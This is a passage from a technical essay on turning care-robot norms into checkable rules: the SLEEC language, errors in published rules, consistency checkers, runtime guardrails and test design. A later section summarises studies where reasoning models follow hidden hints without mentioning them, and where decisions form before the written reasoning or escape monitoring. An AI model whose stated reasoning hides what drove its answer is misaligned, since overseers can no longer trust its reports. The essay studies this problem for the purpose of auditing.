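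The fourth row avoids a mistake that researchers found in a similar robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, including Townsend, 2026) describes a home robot that calls for emergency support when it finds its user on the floor, unless the user does not agree to the call. This time the map has a step for the user's assent, but an unconscious user can't agree, so the robot would not have called for help. The researchers added a second check, in which the robot asks whether the user is okay and looks for a response. A consent step in any ladder should likewise distinguish a refusal from a lack of response.

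Capacity is also harder to establish than the facts on the original ladder. A robot can look up whether a medicine is critical, but it can't look up whether the user has capacity, because capacity may change within hours. The NHS lists panic, extreme tiredness and medication among the causes of temporary changes, and advises assessing capacity when the person has to give consent. A trained health professional usually makes this assessment. Townsend and colleagues leave diagnosis to the robot, but the redrawn ladder needs human judgement at that step too.

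The robot still has to notice when there is reason to doubt the user's capacity to decide. If engineers count every refusal of critical medicine as a reason, a capable person will be assessed each time they refuse, which comes close to treating an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. Better triggers would be a sudden change since the previous day, or a user who can't say what the medicine is for just after it has been explained. A robot could miss or misread these signs, for instance by mistaking deafness for confusion. The questions and triggers come from law and guidance written for human carers, so nurses and users would have to correct this draft as well, and a designer in another country would have to check the local law.

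Stakeholders would have less to rank on the redrawn ladder, because in England they can't simply place safety above a capable adult's informed refusal. But they would still have to decide how often the robot may offer the medicine again and whom it should tell about the refusal. In Ramanayake and Nallur's scoring, an immediate report to a care worker counts the same as disobeying the resident, and each extra reminder does more harm to autonomy. NICE expects home-care workers to raise a refusal with their employer, but under its care-home guideline, the prescriber is told about ongoing refusals only if the resident agrees. Calinescu and colleagues list methods for negotiating such priorities among the unsolved research problems. For one robot in one home, the user could settle much of this beforehand by saying who should be told about a refusal and how many reminders the robot may give.

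## Turning the mapped paths into rules and checking them

A robot needs each falling leg of the ladder as a rule that software can execute, so Townsend and colleagues turn each leg into an English sentence and then into code. The sentence has the form "when A then B unless C", where A is the situation, B is the default response, and C is the defeater. For a vitamin tablet, the sentence would be: when the user refuses medicine that isn't critical, don't give it, unless the refusals have reached a limit, in which case report them to a human supervisor.

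A programmer could write the same default as "if A and not C, then B". Townsend and colleagues chose "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read. It also makes later exceptions easier to add. If a nurse points out that a user who is fasting before an operation shouldn't swallow anything, the stakeholders can add "unless the user is fasting" to the end of the rule and leave the rest alone. In the "if" version, somebody has to find every condition that the new exception overrides and add "and not fasting" to each. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because, unlike in classical logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

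When a rule has no defeater, a reader can't tell whether it has no exceptions or nobody has thought of one. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can incorporate new defeaters but does not guarantee that all of them have been found. Calinescu and colleagues list the need for formal criteria for when to stop looking as an open problem. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

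### The SLEEC language

Townsend and colleagues write their code in the SLEEC language, which is designed for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. The rule writer first declares what the robot can detect, look up and do, then writes the rules in those terms.

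| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something that happens at a particular moment, whether the robot does it or detects it | `UserFallen` |
| Measure | A value the robot can look up: true or false, a number, or a point on an ordered scale | `urgency` (low, medium, high) |
| `within` | The latest time for the response | `CallSupport within 2 minutes` |
| `otherwise` | What to do if the deadline passes | `otherwise SoundAlarm` |
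| `not ... within` | A ban on an event for a stated period | `not LeaveUser within 30 minutes` |
| `unless` | A defeater, with or without a response of its own | `unless userOccupied then RemindLater` |

One example is a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. A second "unless" cancels both duties if the temperature is above 35°C, because such heat suggests a fire, which outweighs the person's privacy. When several "unless" conditions hold, the last one applies, so with a person nearby and a temperature of 40°C, the drone doesn't have to do either.

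In this language, a rule restricts only the events it names, so the care robot may do anything that no rule forbids. The robot reads the measures once, when the trigger occurs, so a later change does not affect a response already under way.

The language also assumes that the value of every measure is immediately available. That is reasonable for `medicationIsCritical` but not for `userHasCapacity`, although the two would look equally simple in the code. An author could at least declare capacity as a scale that includes "not assessed", so that the robot doesn't have to treat it as either true or false.

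### Four sentences and two listings

Townsend and colleagues derive one sentence from each of the care robot's four falling legs:

1. When the medicine is critical and its urgency is high, the robot gives it and calls support immediately.
2. When the medicine is critical and its urgency is moderate or low, the robot stands off for two hours before giving it and calling support.
3. When the medicine is not critical, the robot does not give it, and counts the consecutive requests that ended without a dose.
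4. When the medicine is not critical and the number of attempts is 10, the robot calls support and resets the counter.

They then combine the sentences in pairs, with the second of each pair as the defeater. With shorter names for some events and measures, the two listings contain these rules:

```
Rule1and2
  when ConflictIdentified and critical
  then GiveAndCallSupport within 1 minute
  unless urgency < medium
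    then GiveAndCallSupport within 2 hours

Rule3and4
  when ConflictIdentified and not critical
  then CountRefusal
  unless attempts >= 10
    then CallSupportAndResetCounter
```

The `ConflictIdentified` event follows a refusal. The researchers state that they interpreted "immediately" as within one minute. The ladder, the sentences and the code should describe the same behaviour, but they don't fully agree in any of the five cases below.

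| Case | Ladder | Sentence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give immediately, and call support where necessary | Give and call support immediately | Give and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Give or call support within 2 hours | Wait 2 hours, then give and call support | Give and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Give or call support within 2 hours | Wait 2 hours, then give and call support | Give and call support within 2 hours |
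| Not critical | Do not give | Do not give, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, refused repeatedly | Call support after refusals several days in a row | Call support when the number of attempts is 10 | Call support if the count is already 10 or more |

Suppose a user refuses an antibiotic of medium urgency at 9:00. On the ladder, the robot has until 11:00 to give it or call support. According to the sentence, the robot must wait until 11:00. In the code, the robot checks whether medium is less than medium. It isn't, so the default applies and the robot must give the antibiotic by 9:01. Changing the condition to `urgency < high` would make the exception cover both medium and low urgency, as the sentence does.

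Even with that correction, the code and the sentence would disagree about the two-hour limit. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) formally defines "within" so that an event meets a two-hour limit if it happens at any moment from the trigger until two hours later. Giving the antibiotic at 9:00 would therefore comply with the code but violate the sentence. On this point the code is closer to the ladder, which lets the robot try again at any time in the two hours. A lawyer who approved the sentence would have approved a different rule from the one the robot follows. If the stakeholders do want the robot to wait, they need one rule that bans giving the medicine within two hours and another in which a timer triggers the next step.

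The code has a single event for giving the medicine and calling support. If the user still refuses at 9:30 and the robot calls a nurse without giving the antibiotic, it has followed the ladder but not the code. This may be the most serious difference for the user, because the robot can't comply with the code without giving the dose. Separate events for the two actions would solve this.

The code has no rule for "do not give". When the user refuses a vitamin tablet, the robot has to count the refusal, but no rule stops it from giving the tablet anyway, and a robot whose job is to give people their medicine might well do so. The stakeholders could ban giving the tablet within 24 hours of a refusal, but that would also block the tablet if the user changed their mind during that time. Adding "unless the user agrees" wouldn't help, because the robot would check for agreement only at the moment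 of the refusal. A better solution is to declare a separate event for giving medicine against a refusal and ban only that event.

Ten refusals take ten days if the robot offers the tablet once a day, but less than two hours if it asks every ten minutes. Neither clearly matches "several days in a row". The listing also has no rule that resets the counter when the user accepts a tablet, so ten refusals spread over a year could count as consecutive. Other software might reset the counter, but the rules don't require it.

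The code also calls support one refusal late. The trace below assumes that the counter starts at zero and that only `CountRefusal` raises it.

| Refusal | Count when the robot checks | Response | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | Count the refusal | 1 |
| 10th | 9 | Count the refusal | 10 |
| 11th | 10 | Call support and reset | 0 |
| 12th | 0 | Count the refusal | 1 |

On the tenth refusal the count is still 9, so the robot only raises it to 10. It calls support on the eleventh refusal and again on the twenty-second. If another part of the software raised the count with each offer, before the user answered, the robot would call on the tenth refusal. Either is possible because the listing does not define how the event `CountRefusal` changes the measure `attempts`.

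The rule also gives no deadline for calling support. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition of the language, a response without a deadline may come at any time. Feng and colleagues treat a missing deadline as zero, so the response has to come at once. The same line of code can therefore mean "call support now" in one checking tool and "call support eventually" in another. Rule writers can avoid this by giving every response a deadline.

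### What automated checking finds

A checking program treats a set of rules as a description of which timelines are allowed. A timeline is a series of moments, each with a clock time, the events that happen then and the value of every measure. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into logic and use software to search for timelines that reveal one of five faults.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
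| Vacuous conflict | Nothing can trigger the rule without some rule being broken | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but never within 40 minutes of one |
| Situational conflict | The rule works in some situations but can't be obeyed in others | A smoke alarm goes off soon after a user has refused an emergency call |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow anything new | Open the curtains within 30 minutes, when other rules already ensure it within 20 |
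| Over-restriction | The rules rule out something the system is meant to do | Stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but call support within 10 and leave within 15 minutes of calling |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that somebody has listed as a concern | The robot gives a vitamin tablet that the user has refused |

Let L(R) be the set of timelines that the rules R allow, and L(c) the set of timelines that contain a behaviour c. Their intersection, L(R) ∩ L(c), is the set of allowed timelines that contain c. If c is a harm, the rules are insufficient when this intersection is not empty. If c is something the robot should be able to do, the rules are over-restrictive when the intersection is empty. A rule r is redundant when removing it from R would allow no new timelines.

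Calinescu and colleagues also found a situational conflict in the rules for the home robot that calls for help after a fall. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user is on the floor and does not agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes. The robot can follow either rule alone, but sometimes it cannot follow both. Suppose the user falls at 9:00 and refuses help, and the alarm goes off at 9:01. The robot must call by 9:03 but must not call before 9:04. If the alarm goes off at 9:03 instead, there is no conflict, because the robot can call between 9:04 and 9:05. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises when the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, but under the times in their rules, it arises only when the alarm goes off within two.

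They resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to call about the smoke. Adding "unless there is smoke" to the ban would not have worked, because the robot would check for smoke at 9:00, before the alarm. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no smoke, so a conscious user who refuses help is now protected from a call for one minute instead of four. The checker can confirm that the conflict is gone, but stakeholders have to decide whether this loss of protection is acceptable.

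The checking tools differ in how many rules they check together. One approach compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. Feng and colleagues' approach checks the whole set, which matters when a fault arises only from three rules in combination. For example, one rule may require the robot to signal as soon as someone asks for the curtains to be opened, and another may require it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires it to open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant given both of these rules, but not given either one alone.

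### Evaluations of the tools

Feng and colleagues tested their checker on nine case studies, including care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and factory robots. Eight people wrote 233 rules, and the researchers report 62 faults, about one for every four rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) also describe eight people and 233 rules in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, but they report 40 faults. On either count, people with relevant expertise often wrote rules that didn't fit together.

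Finding a fault is only useful if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. In the first version of the tool, conflict reports listed every measure at every moment, and the case studies had 25 measures on average. Kolyakov and colleagues changed the reports to show only the measures that the conflicting rules use. They then asked a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor to resolve one situational conflict and one insufficiency with each version. All four were faster with the new version, and the average time, calculated from the individual results, fell by 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficiencies.

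With four participants, these percentages are rough. Each person also had different cases for the two versions, and the researchers attribute part of the gain to autocomplete. The new version helped less consistently with insufficiency. It lists the existing rules that mention the relevant events, which was useful when there were three but not much better than reading the whole set when there were nine.

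*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes using a language model to explain conflicts between rules. The checker reports a conflict as a string of event names, measure values and clock ticks, which few lawyers could interpret. The language model describes the situation in ordinary English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four deliberate faults.

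| Rule set | Help from the language model | Faults repaired | Time | Rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | No | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes, unfinished | 6 |
| Home-care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes, unfinished | 8 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

The average time per repair fell by 63%. Both groups worked with the language model first, then without it on the other rule set, so practice should have favoured the unaided attempts, though fatigue may have done the opposite. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

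Both studies measured how quickly people removed faults, which is weak evidence that the resulting rules were good. People can remove a conflict by deleting one of the rules, and "remove rule" is among the repairs the language model can suggest. Its suggestions raise the same concern as the recommendations in the missile experiment. Someone short of time may accept a repair because it makes the error message disappear. A better study would ask the experts beforehand what the robot should do in several specific situations, then compare the repaired rules with their answers.

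### A consistent rule that nobody meant

The care robot's two listings would pass any check for conflicts. One applies only to critical medicine and the other only to non-critical medicine. Neither forbids anything, so the robot can always obey them by doing everything they require. Neither makes the other redundant, but the robot would still give the medium-urgency antibiotic within a minute and call support on the eleventh refusal.

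A checker could find the missing ban on giving the vitamin tablet only if somebody had entered "the robot gives non-critical medicine after a refusal" as a concern, and it could find the mistake about medium urgency only if somebody had entered the correct behaviour. A checker compares one formal statement with another, and no program can detect from the statements alone that the nurse meant "below high" when the code has "below medium".

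Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They argue that SLEEC rules leave stakeholders' intentions implicit. In their method, analysts first record each goal with its source, the principle behind it and the condition it should achieve. Software then translates the goals and the tasks that serve them into SLEEC rules and checks the result.

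They tried it on a network of body sensors for patients. The checker found a conflict when a patient switches to partial monitoring just as outdoor tracking is starting. The tracking rule requires the system to proceed within 300 seconds, but the new consent forbids it. Because the rules came from recorded goals, the analysts could trace the conflict to a clash between the patient's consent and the purpose of monitoring. Automatic translation also removes a step at which people make mistakes like those in the care robot's listings, but any mistake in a recorded goal still carries over into the rules.

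Stakeholders therefore need to see what the rules do in particular cases, not just approve their wording. The most revealing cases lie on either side of a boundary: each value of urgency, the tenth and eleventh refusals, and the moments just before and after two hours. An analyst can ask a nurse what should happen in each case before showing her the code, then trace the rules by hand as above. This takes an afternoon and requires no software.

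### Conditions that are partly true

Some conditions have no clear boundary. In one much-used SLEEC example, a robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express such conditions in fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

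For "dressed", the user gives each kind of garment a score and chooses a threshold, such as 0.8. A top worth 0.4 and trousers worth 0.5 add up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. One sock and a hat, at 0.12 and 0.11, do not come close. For "distressed", the robot combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature by means of many small rules, each of which leads to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The overall score is a weighted average:

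D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Dᵢ is the level of distress given by rule i, and wᵢ is how well the user's readings fit that rule, based on the worst-fitting reading. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The calculation makes the judgement explicit, and a user can adjust the scores. But the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody still has to choose the threshold. A user with a score of 0.59 gets the opposite result. A raised heart rate may also come from exercise. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with only this example and report no trial with users. If the care robot rated urgency from 0 to 1, the stakeholders would still have to decide at what score the two-hour exception begins.

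Assadi and Inverardi also replace "unless" with "if, then, else", which they consider less ambiguous. The engineer then has to reorder the conditions, because an "unless" rule applies the last true condition and an "if, then, else" rule applies the first. If the vitamin rule began "if the user refuses, count the refusal", the robot would never reach the branch for repeated refusals.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

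*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) showed how to translate SLEEC rules into classical logic, so that software can work out a robot's obligations from what it observes. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) described how to build this into a separate layer of software that monitors the situation, finds the obligation that applies and instructs the robot to carry it out. Because the layer is separate, people can change the rules without rewriting the robot's other software.

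De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation. They generated 750 random combinations of conditions and ran them with simulated sensor readings on a small wheeled robot. The layer selected the correct obligation every time, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Rule evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It was still only around 15 milliseconds at about the size of the largest published rule set they considered, which has 39 rules.

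"Correct" here means the obligation followed from the rules. The same layer would enforce a mistaken rule just as reliably, and could make the care robot give the antibiotic within a minute. De Sanctis and colleagues revised their nine rules after interviews with four researchers who work on such rules, but they acknowledge that the rules may still miss ethically relevant situations.

De Sanctis and colleagues' version of the language also has the word "after", as in a rule to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. The care robot's stakeholders could use it to write "stand off for two hours" directly. But when the researchers demonstrated one of their rules on a real humanoid robot, the prototype did not yet implement time limits.

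Calinescu and colleagues propose using the rules both to train AI agents and to check their decisions in use. During training, developers label situations as satisfying or violating a rule, so that the agent can learn the difference. Once the agent is in use, separate guardrails monitor its decisions and block those that break a rule. Developers can update the guardrails when a user's consent or an emergency procedure changes, without fully retraining the agent. They also have to decide how often the agent should recheck each measure, since consent may last for weeks while sensor readings change in a fraction of a second.

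Before deployment, engineers can also check a model of the agent's design against the rules. In one example from Calinescu and colleagues, the design had the home robot finish its current task before it responded to an emergency. The checker produced a timeline in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot did not call for help until after the four-minute limit. The engineers could then correct the design. But the check covers only the engineers' model of the robot, and a trained network may behave in ways the model leaves out.

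## Testing whether the system behaves as the map says

The checking software examines only the rules and the engineers' model of the robot, so somebody still has to test the robot itself. "The robot follows the ladder" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that in each mapped situation, the robot takes the action at the end of the matching falling leg. The stronger claim is that the robot first establishes the states of knowledge on the ladder, such as whether the medicine is critical, and acts on them.

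Suppose two robots both take no further action when someone refuses a vitamin tablet. One has looked up the tablet and found that it isn't critical. The other has learned from its training that medicines in white boxes can wait. They behave the same way until the pharmacy changes its packaging, after which the second robot may misjudge which medicines can wait.

To support the claim about outputs, a tester needs records of what the robot did in known situations. The claim about steps requires evidence from inside the robot, preferably from changing one internal state and seeing whether the action changes too. Townsend and colleagues say mapping a decision gives auditors a clear process for tracing how the decision emerges and what information it uses. That is reasonable for a robot that runs their rules as code, but if the robot learned its behaviour, the map documents only what the designers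 intended.

### Eighteen cases for the care robot

The robot's response on the four-leg ladder depends on whether the medicine is critical, how urgent it is and how many times in a row the user has already refused it. Two levels of criticality, three of urgency and three refusal counts give 18 cases. The count excludes the present refusal, so a count of 9 means the user is now refusing for the tenth time.

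In every trial, a dose is due and the user refuses it. The tester records whether the robot gives the dose, whether and when it calls support, and the count it stores. The trials need either a simulator or an actor with dummy medicine, because in half the cases the robot may give a dose to someone who has refused it.

| Medicine | Urgency | Count 0 | Count 9 | Count 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | Give at once | Give at once | Give at once |
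| Critical | Medium | Give or call support within 2 hours | Give or call support within 2 hours | Give or call support within 2 hours |
| Critical | Low | Give or call support within 2 hours | Give or call support within 2 hours | Give or call support within 2 hours |
| Not critical | High | Leave it and count | Leave it and call support | Leave it and call support |
| Not critical | Medium | Leave it and count | Leave it and call support | Leave it and call support |
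| Not critical | Low | Leave it and count | Leave it and call support | Leave it and call support |

A medicine can be urgent without being critical, like a travel-sickness tablet just before a journey. The tester should write down the expected actions before the trials, taking them from the ladder. If they come from the code, they will include its mistakes and the test will miss them.

A robot that ran the published code exactly, and never gave a refused vitamin, would fail three of the 18 cases, the non-critical ones with a count of 9, because the code calls support one refusal late. It would pass the medium-urgency cases despite the mistake in the code, because one minute is also within two hours.

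The tester can catch that mistake by changing one factor at a time and comparing the results. Medium and low urgency should get the same treatment, but this robot might take an hour over one and a minute over the other. The table contains 33 pairs of cases that are one step apart on a single factor. The expected actions differ in 15 pairs and are the same in 18. Testers can easily neglect the pairs where the actions should be the same. A robot that gives an antibiotic sooner after ten refusals than after none is using the refusal count where the ladder doesn't. A nurse might approve, but the robot's behavior would still differ from what the stakeholders mapped.

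A robot that calls support on the tenth refusal and then resets its counter will never store a 10, so the tester has to enter that value by hand to see whether the robot recovers from a missed call. Testing a count of 8 as well would add six cases and catch a robot that calls support one refusal too early.

The tester then varies things that should make no difference, such as the colour of the box, the user's accent, the time of day and whether the refusal is polite. This is most useful in cases next to a boundary, where a small influence is most likely to change the result. Putting insulin in a white box would expose the robot that judges medicines by their packaging.

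This ladder leaves out some facts that should affect what the robot does. For example, a robot that withholds insulin from the man who isn't going to eat fails the test, because the ladder doesn't include whether he will eat. The tester should show such failures to the stakeholders before engineers "correct" the robot, because the map may be wrong.

A learned system may also respond differently when the same case is repeated. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty passes in twenty runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 passes in a row.

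A full pass shows that this version of the robot gave the mapped responses in these combinations, within that margin. It doesn't cover a sleeping user or two medicines that are due at once. If the tester typed in "critical" by hand, a pass also doesn't show that the robot can tell which medicines are critical. The test ends when the robot calls support, although Townsend and colleagues write that after ten refusals the support team needs to give the medicine. A robot that looked up its action in a table of 18 entries, without weighing anything, would also pass.

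### Looking for the steps inside

How a tester can look for the steps depends on how engineers built the system.

In a system with separate modules, one module might diagnose the situation and write "not critical" to a log, and another might plan the response. The tester can match the log entries to the circles on the ladder. But an entry doesn't show that the planner used the diagnosis, because the planner may take the medicine's name straight from the database. To find out, the tester can change "not critical" to "critical" before the planner reads it and keep everything else the same. If the robot's action doesn't change in a case where it should, the planner isn't using the diagnosis.

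A single network trained end to end to turn images and sound into movement has no log entry for "critical". Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the information affects its behaviour. Researchers test that by steering, which means altering the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes.

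Some robot models also explain themselves in words, and it matters whether the explanation comes before or after the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares the two orders. Let d be the decision, v what the robot sees, i its instructions and r its written reasoning:

- Think, then act: P(d | v, i, r)
- Decide, then explain: P(d | v, i)

If the system produces its explanation after its decision, the explanation cannot have affected the decision, so it is no evidence of the steps behind it, even if it covers every box on the ladder. If the reasoning comes first, it can affect the decision, but the tester still has to show that it does.

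The reasoning that a language-model agent writes out resembles the verbal protocols of Rasmussen's control-room operators, who could not put their practised routines into words. Rasmussen added that people may use different information in a routine task than they use consciously, and may be unable to say what that information is. He gave the example of an owner who has opened a bicycle's code lock for years, tries to remember the code, and suddenly can't open the lock. The owner may be able to open it again only after turning away and thinking about something else.

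Rasmussen suggested studying people while they are still learning a skill, when the change from one procedure to another may show in what they say. Engineers can similarly study saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

### Coding a trace onto the ladder

Rasmussen marked the protocols on a shorthand diagram of the ladder so that he could find his way around them quickly. He used a 0 for each statement of knowledge and an X for each activity. The diagram showed which states an operator mentioned most often and where the operator skipped steps.

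An analyst could code an agent's trace, the record of its text and actions, in the same way. The analyst should also separate what the software logged from what the agent wrote, because a logged database query did take place, but the agent may write "I checked the medicine list" without having done so. An invented trace for a refused vitamin tablet might look like this.

| Entry in the trace | Source | Code | Place on the ladder |
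|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal detected | Log | 0 | Alert |
| Query to the medicine list | Log | X | Observe |
| Vitamin D, two earlier refusals | Log | 0 | Information |
| "This medicine is not critical" | Agent's text | 0 | System state |
| "I should leave it and record the refusal" | Agent's text | 0 | Task |
| Refusal recorded | Log | X | Execute |

The trace leaps from system state to task and contains no options or goals. The analyst should hope to find this, because the stakeholders ranked the goals in advance. If the agent had written "he gets upset when I insist, and keeping him calm matters more than the tablet", it would have been ranking goals itself. Such a sentence is good reason to investigate, even if it turns out not to have affected the action. But its absence doesn't prove that the agent left the ranking to people.

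Two analysts should code the same traces independently, since a sentence such as "he doesn't need it" could be coded as a system state or as a judgement about goals. Rasmussen's shorthand is a precedent only for the notation. The experiments below on written reasoning test for one particular influence or decision rather than sorting the text into the steps of a ladder.

### Does the written reasoning reflect what determined the answer?

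A common way to test this is to slip a hint into a question and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer, making 41,832 runs. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another said that the model itself had chosen B in an earlier conversation.

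Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. A language model acting as judge then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases it judged. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation and 79.4% for a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answers. Some models may have switched for unrelated reasons, so not every missing acknowledgement is a failure.

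The rates also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. The two methods disagreed most about the professor hint, where the judge gave 53.9% and the keyword method gave 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Analysts who code traces onto a ladder will face the same choice, because an agent can write "critical" in a trace without acting on criticality.

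In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A care provider that stored only the robot's final messages would lose much of this evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short text has to omit some of what went on inside the model. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots in the cases where the hint went unmentioned. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered even though it didn't mention the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one.

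Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following answers would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference. They take the improvement as a sign that the missing mentions were often omissions. That is plausible for the professor hint, but someone investigating a missed dose has only the one trace the robot wrote that day.

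A gap in the trace therefore doesn't show that the agent skipped the step. A better test is to edit one state of knowledge, for example by changing "this is a vitamin" to "this is insulin", and let the agent continue. If it still leaves the dose, its action probably didn't depend on that sentence. The analyst also has to edit the logged data to match, or the agent may detect the contradiction and correct it.

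### When the decision forms

A model may write even detailed reasoning after it has in effect made its choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe predicted the choice with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model's internal activity reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. In those examples, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

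*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model that can choose to act or abstain. The researchers' probe, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, got between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. That was no better than a prediction from the text alone. It scored 0.976 at the end. The researchers warn that by then the model's internal activity may contain information copied from the reasoning it has just written, so a match at that point doesn't show that the stated reason was there from the start.

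A probe may detect the word that the model is about to write, not its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the two by testing a probe just before the model names a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe found the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%).

The difference may lie in the tasks. Some requests obviously call for a tool, while a puzzle with several linked rules is hard to solve at a glance. A care agent could settle a routine vitamin refusal at once but have to work through an unusual refusal, so its developers would need to test the two kinds of case separately.

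Written reasoning may also become less available. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When an agent writes no reasoning, an analyst can code only the logged events. If stakeholders need to inspect a particular step, engineers can build it as a separate module. For the care robot, one module could record whether the medicine is critical, and the planner could receive that entry but not the medicine's name.

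## What a decision ladder leaves out and which methods supply it

A robot can match its decision ladder in every test and still choose badly, because a ladder covers little beyond what someone has to establish before acting. Other phases of cognitive work analysis cover some of what the ladder omits. Other omissions, such as probabilities, require a method from outside the framework.

### How sure, and how much it matters

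A circle on the ladder contains a conclusion but not the degree of confidence in it. When the red light comes on, the driver whose temperature sensor failed twice that winter concludes that the sensor has failed again. The circle contains the same conclusion whether the driver is 60% or 99% sure. The ladder also doesn't show how much worse a ruined engine would be than a missed appointment.

Decision theorists divide a decision into separate parts, which Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) list in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* as judgement (predicting what each option would lead to), preference (weighing costs, risks and benefits) and choice (combining the two). A decision tree shows these parts as branches with numbers.

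Suppose, counting only money, that leaving the motorway costs the driver £50 for the missed appointment. Driving on costs £3,000 if the engine really is overheating and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is overheating, the expected costs are:

- Leave at the next exit: £50
- Drive on: p × £3,000

Leaving is cheaper whenever p is above 50/3,000, or about 1.7%. A driver who is 90% sure that the sensor is at fault should still leave, because driving on has an expected cost of £300, compared with £50 for leaving. The ladder shows that this driver identified the wrong system state, and the tree shows that the driver also treated 90% as certainty.

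An influence diagram contains the same information as a decision tree but is more compact. It has one node each for the engine's condition, the warning light, the driver's choice and the cost. Arrows show what depends on what, and the numbers are in tables behind the nodes. A tree needs a new set of branches for every combination, so it soon becomes too big to read.

Somebody has to supply the numbers for either diagram. A designer could estimate how likely a missed antibiotic is to cause a relapse, but setting a numerical penalty for overruling the user would bring back the fixed number of points for autonomy that Kagan's argument counts against. It makes more sense to use a tree to predict consequences and leave the ranking of goals to the people with the authority to do it.

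### How long the steps take

The ladder shows the order of steps but not how long they take. The crew that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 had about four minutes between hitting the birds and reaching the water. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* reports US accident investigators' findings that the crew finished only a third of their checklist, which was meant for a total loss of thrust above 20,000 feet. They also lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines too badly damaged to restart.

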